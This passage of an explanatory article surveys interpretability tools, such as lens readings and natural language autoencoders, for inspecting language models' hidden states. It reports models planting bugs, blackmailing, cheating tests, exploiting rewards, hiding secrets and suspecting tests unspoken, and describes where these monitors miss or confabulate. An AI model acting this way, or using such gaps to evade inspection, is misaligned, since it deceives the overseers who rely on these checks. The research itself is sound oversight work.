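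Among the audits of Claude models, only the blackmail case included an intervention. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the misbehaviour was already visible in the transcript, and the lens adds evidence about whether the model internally represented what it was doing. When the model planted the bug, "panic" appeared in the lens readings at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its text mentioned deception. But these are individual examples, and it is easier to find a telling word when you already know what the model did. The researchers also warn that some lens readings make no sense to them.

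The two specially trained models allowed a better comparison because the researchers also had versions without the harmful training. They gave both versions of the coding model 40 ordinary requests, made each reply begin with "I", and counted words about deception among the lens's top ten. These words were common in the model trained to cheat, even when the request included no test to cheat on, and almost never appeared in the version without that training.

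However, the words already appeared at an earlier stage, after the model had been trained on documents about cheating but before it had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They may therefore reflect an association from those documents rather than an intention to sabotage the code it was about to write. The lens is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but a reading like this wouldn't prove that a particular piece of code is bad.

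In the other model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for unrelated questions such as simple multiplication. Neither word ever appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. An inspector who didn't know the hidden aim would still have to distinguish these two words from ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

The lens can also conflict with what a model writes. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly under the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Someone who read only these replies could easily think the model preferred it. When the researchers instead started the reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong guess at someone else's preference,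 the model defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Lists of words don't show how the concepts fit together. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a hidden state in sentences. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under inspection. The verbaliser receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token's usual vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the hidden state. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, NLAs work this way because nobody knows what a hidden state encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

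Training rewards both copies when the hidden state is rebuilt accurately. The researchers measure accuracy by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect result, like the $R^2$ score for probes. The copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each hidden state, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6 to 0.8, so even the finished NLAs lose 20% to 40% of the variance.

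The score also doesn't measure how much of the description is true. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. It was right about general themes more often than about details, and claims it repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

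Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is inherent in the method. A description can contain enough information to pick out the right hidden state and still be wrong about what that state does. If the verbaliser tends to mention the chronicle when it receives a hidden state about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that association, and the false claim will help it as much as a true one.

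An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They deleted single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most harm. Deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so some of the false claims evidently helped the reconstructor.

Another reason a high score can hide an important omission is that the omitted fact may account for little of the variance. If a fact affects only directions that hold a share $s$ of the variance, mentioning it can raise the FVE by at most $s$. For example, if a token count accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the NLA's FVE by at most 0.001, and using those words to describe the topic might raise the FVE more. A description that doesn't mention the count is therefore little evidence that the model has none.

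This might also explain some results from longer training. In Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's hidden states improved on every test over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, they revealed less about how the model solved maths problems and which period a text came from, although the hidden states rebuilt from them kept getting more accurate.

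When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Penalising them in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate with little of that vagueness. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues instead trained the reconstructor to predict the whole range of hidden states that fit a description, which limited the growth of confabulation in three families of models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately, which seems sensible because one paragraph can mix true and false claims.

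### Whether the text is a better witness than a self-report

An NLA's descriptions are grounded to some degree in the hidden state, even when they aren't accurate, because training rewards the verbaliser according to that state rather than for matching text somebody else wrote. This gives them one clear advantage over ordinary self-reports.

One experiment also provides causal evidence that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit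 didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering wasn't simply making a word from the description more likely. But the model's original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

NLAs also revealed suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 didn't express. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, no response mentioned a test. The NLA flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The share of test-aware responses tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

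In the blackmail scenario, however, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model stated openly, so an NLA can miss even what is written in the text. The sample of 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where the model expressed it, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test either.

These figures compare the NLA with what the model said without being asked. Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA descriptions with the model's answers to direct questions. They had Qwen3-8B judge an author's age group, an author's native language or a book's historical period, using either the text or NLA descriptions of its hidden states as it read the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question.

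This is probably the best evidence that a model's hidden states can contain something it fails to report when asked directly. But the verbaliser had extra training, including on examples written by a stronger model, so it may have learned to draw some of these conclusions itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the gap may be smaller in stronger models.

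Self-reports are least useful when a model has learned to hide something, and the evidence for NLAs is stronger in this case. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the secret-keeping version and used an NLA to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI agent used an NLA to discover the aim of a model trained to exploit its reward system, without seeing that model's training data. This depended on choosing the right layer, because the descriptions from NLAs for a later layer included particular biases but not the overall aim.

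#### Explaining why a model did something

The results are much worse for questions about causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested explanations by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two inputs to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

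In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

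Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the tokens just before a model's reply could barely predict whether the model would answer A or B, with an AUROC of 0.55.

An NLA therefore looks like a better source of leads than a self-report, especially about things a model conceals, but not yet a better source of explanations. Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits affect their own behaviour. The training also improved the models' predictions in settings it hadn't covered. The researchers don't claim that it works by introspection.

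### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it acts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each, and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. The model wrote these reflections with principles from Anthropic's constitution in view, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the reflections alone.

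None of the tests asked the model to reflect. In one set, the model had to summarize progress from a record of work in which an agent had planted a bug. In another, it had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for clear dishonesty. The researchers also removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

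| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Pages of ethical reflection might make a model more honest for many reasons, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of shared representations. The removal experiment is more informative. In the planted-bug test, removing the words undid most of the improvement but had no effect on the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked through representations of what the model might say. The other test is less clear because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the trained model's increase in deception may be unrelated to the training.

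This gives inspectors some reason to think that the J-lens shows concepts the model reasons with. It also means that training a model to say different things can change what the lens shows. If a developer has trained a model to talk about honesty, finding "honest" in its J-space is not fully independent evidence that the model is honest.

### What may not pass through words

The J-space holds less than a tenth of the variation in a model's hidden states, but it may hold a larger share of what matters to inspectors. The researchers tested questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying a country. They built a probe for that step and split it into a J-space part, with roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6% when the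 researchers kept the new concept from entering the J-space by another route.

A plan that needs several unfamiliar steps is therefore fairly likely to leave traces under the lens, but practised behaviour may not. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5, its multi-step reasoning collapsed, but it could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. It also breaks lines at the right width without any number appearing under the lens. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough.

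Some concepts also have no single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and the inspector has to realise they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer expressions, and checks that the ranking of candidates changes when the researchers swap the hidden state. NLAs can also describe longer concepts, but they may share a deeper limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

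The compute each method needs affects what inspectors can do in practice. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so inspectors could run it on everything a model processes. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so using one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Probes take little compute and don't depend on words, but each one detects only what someone thought to look for.

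One of the Opus 4.6 audits shows how the methods can work together. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing which internal features had contributed to the reply. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.
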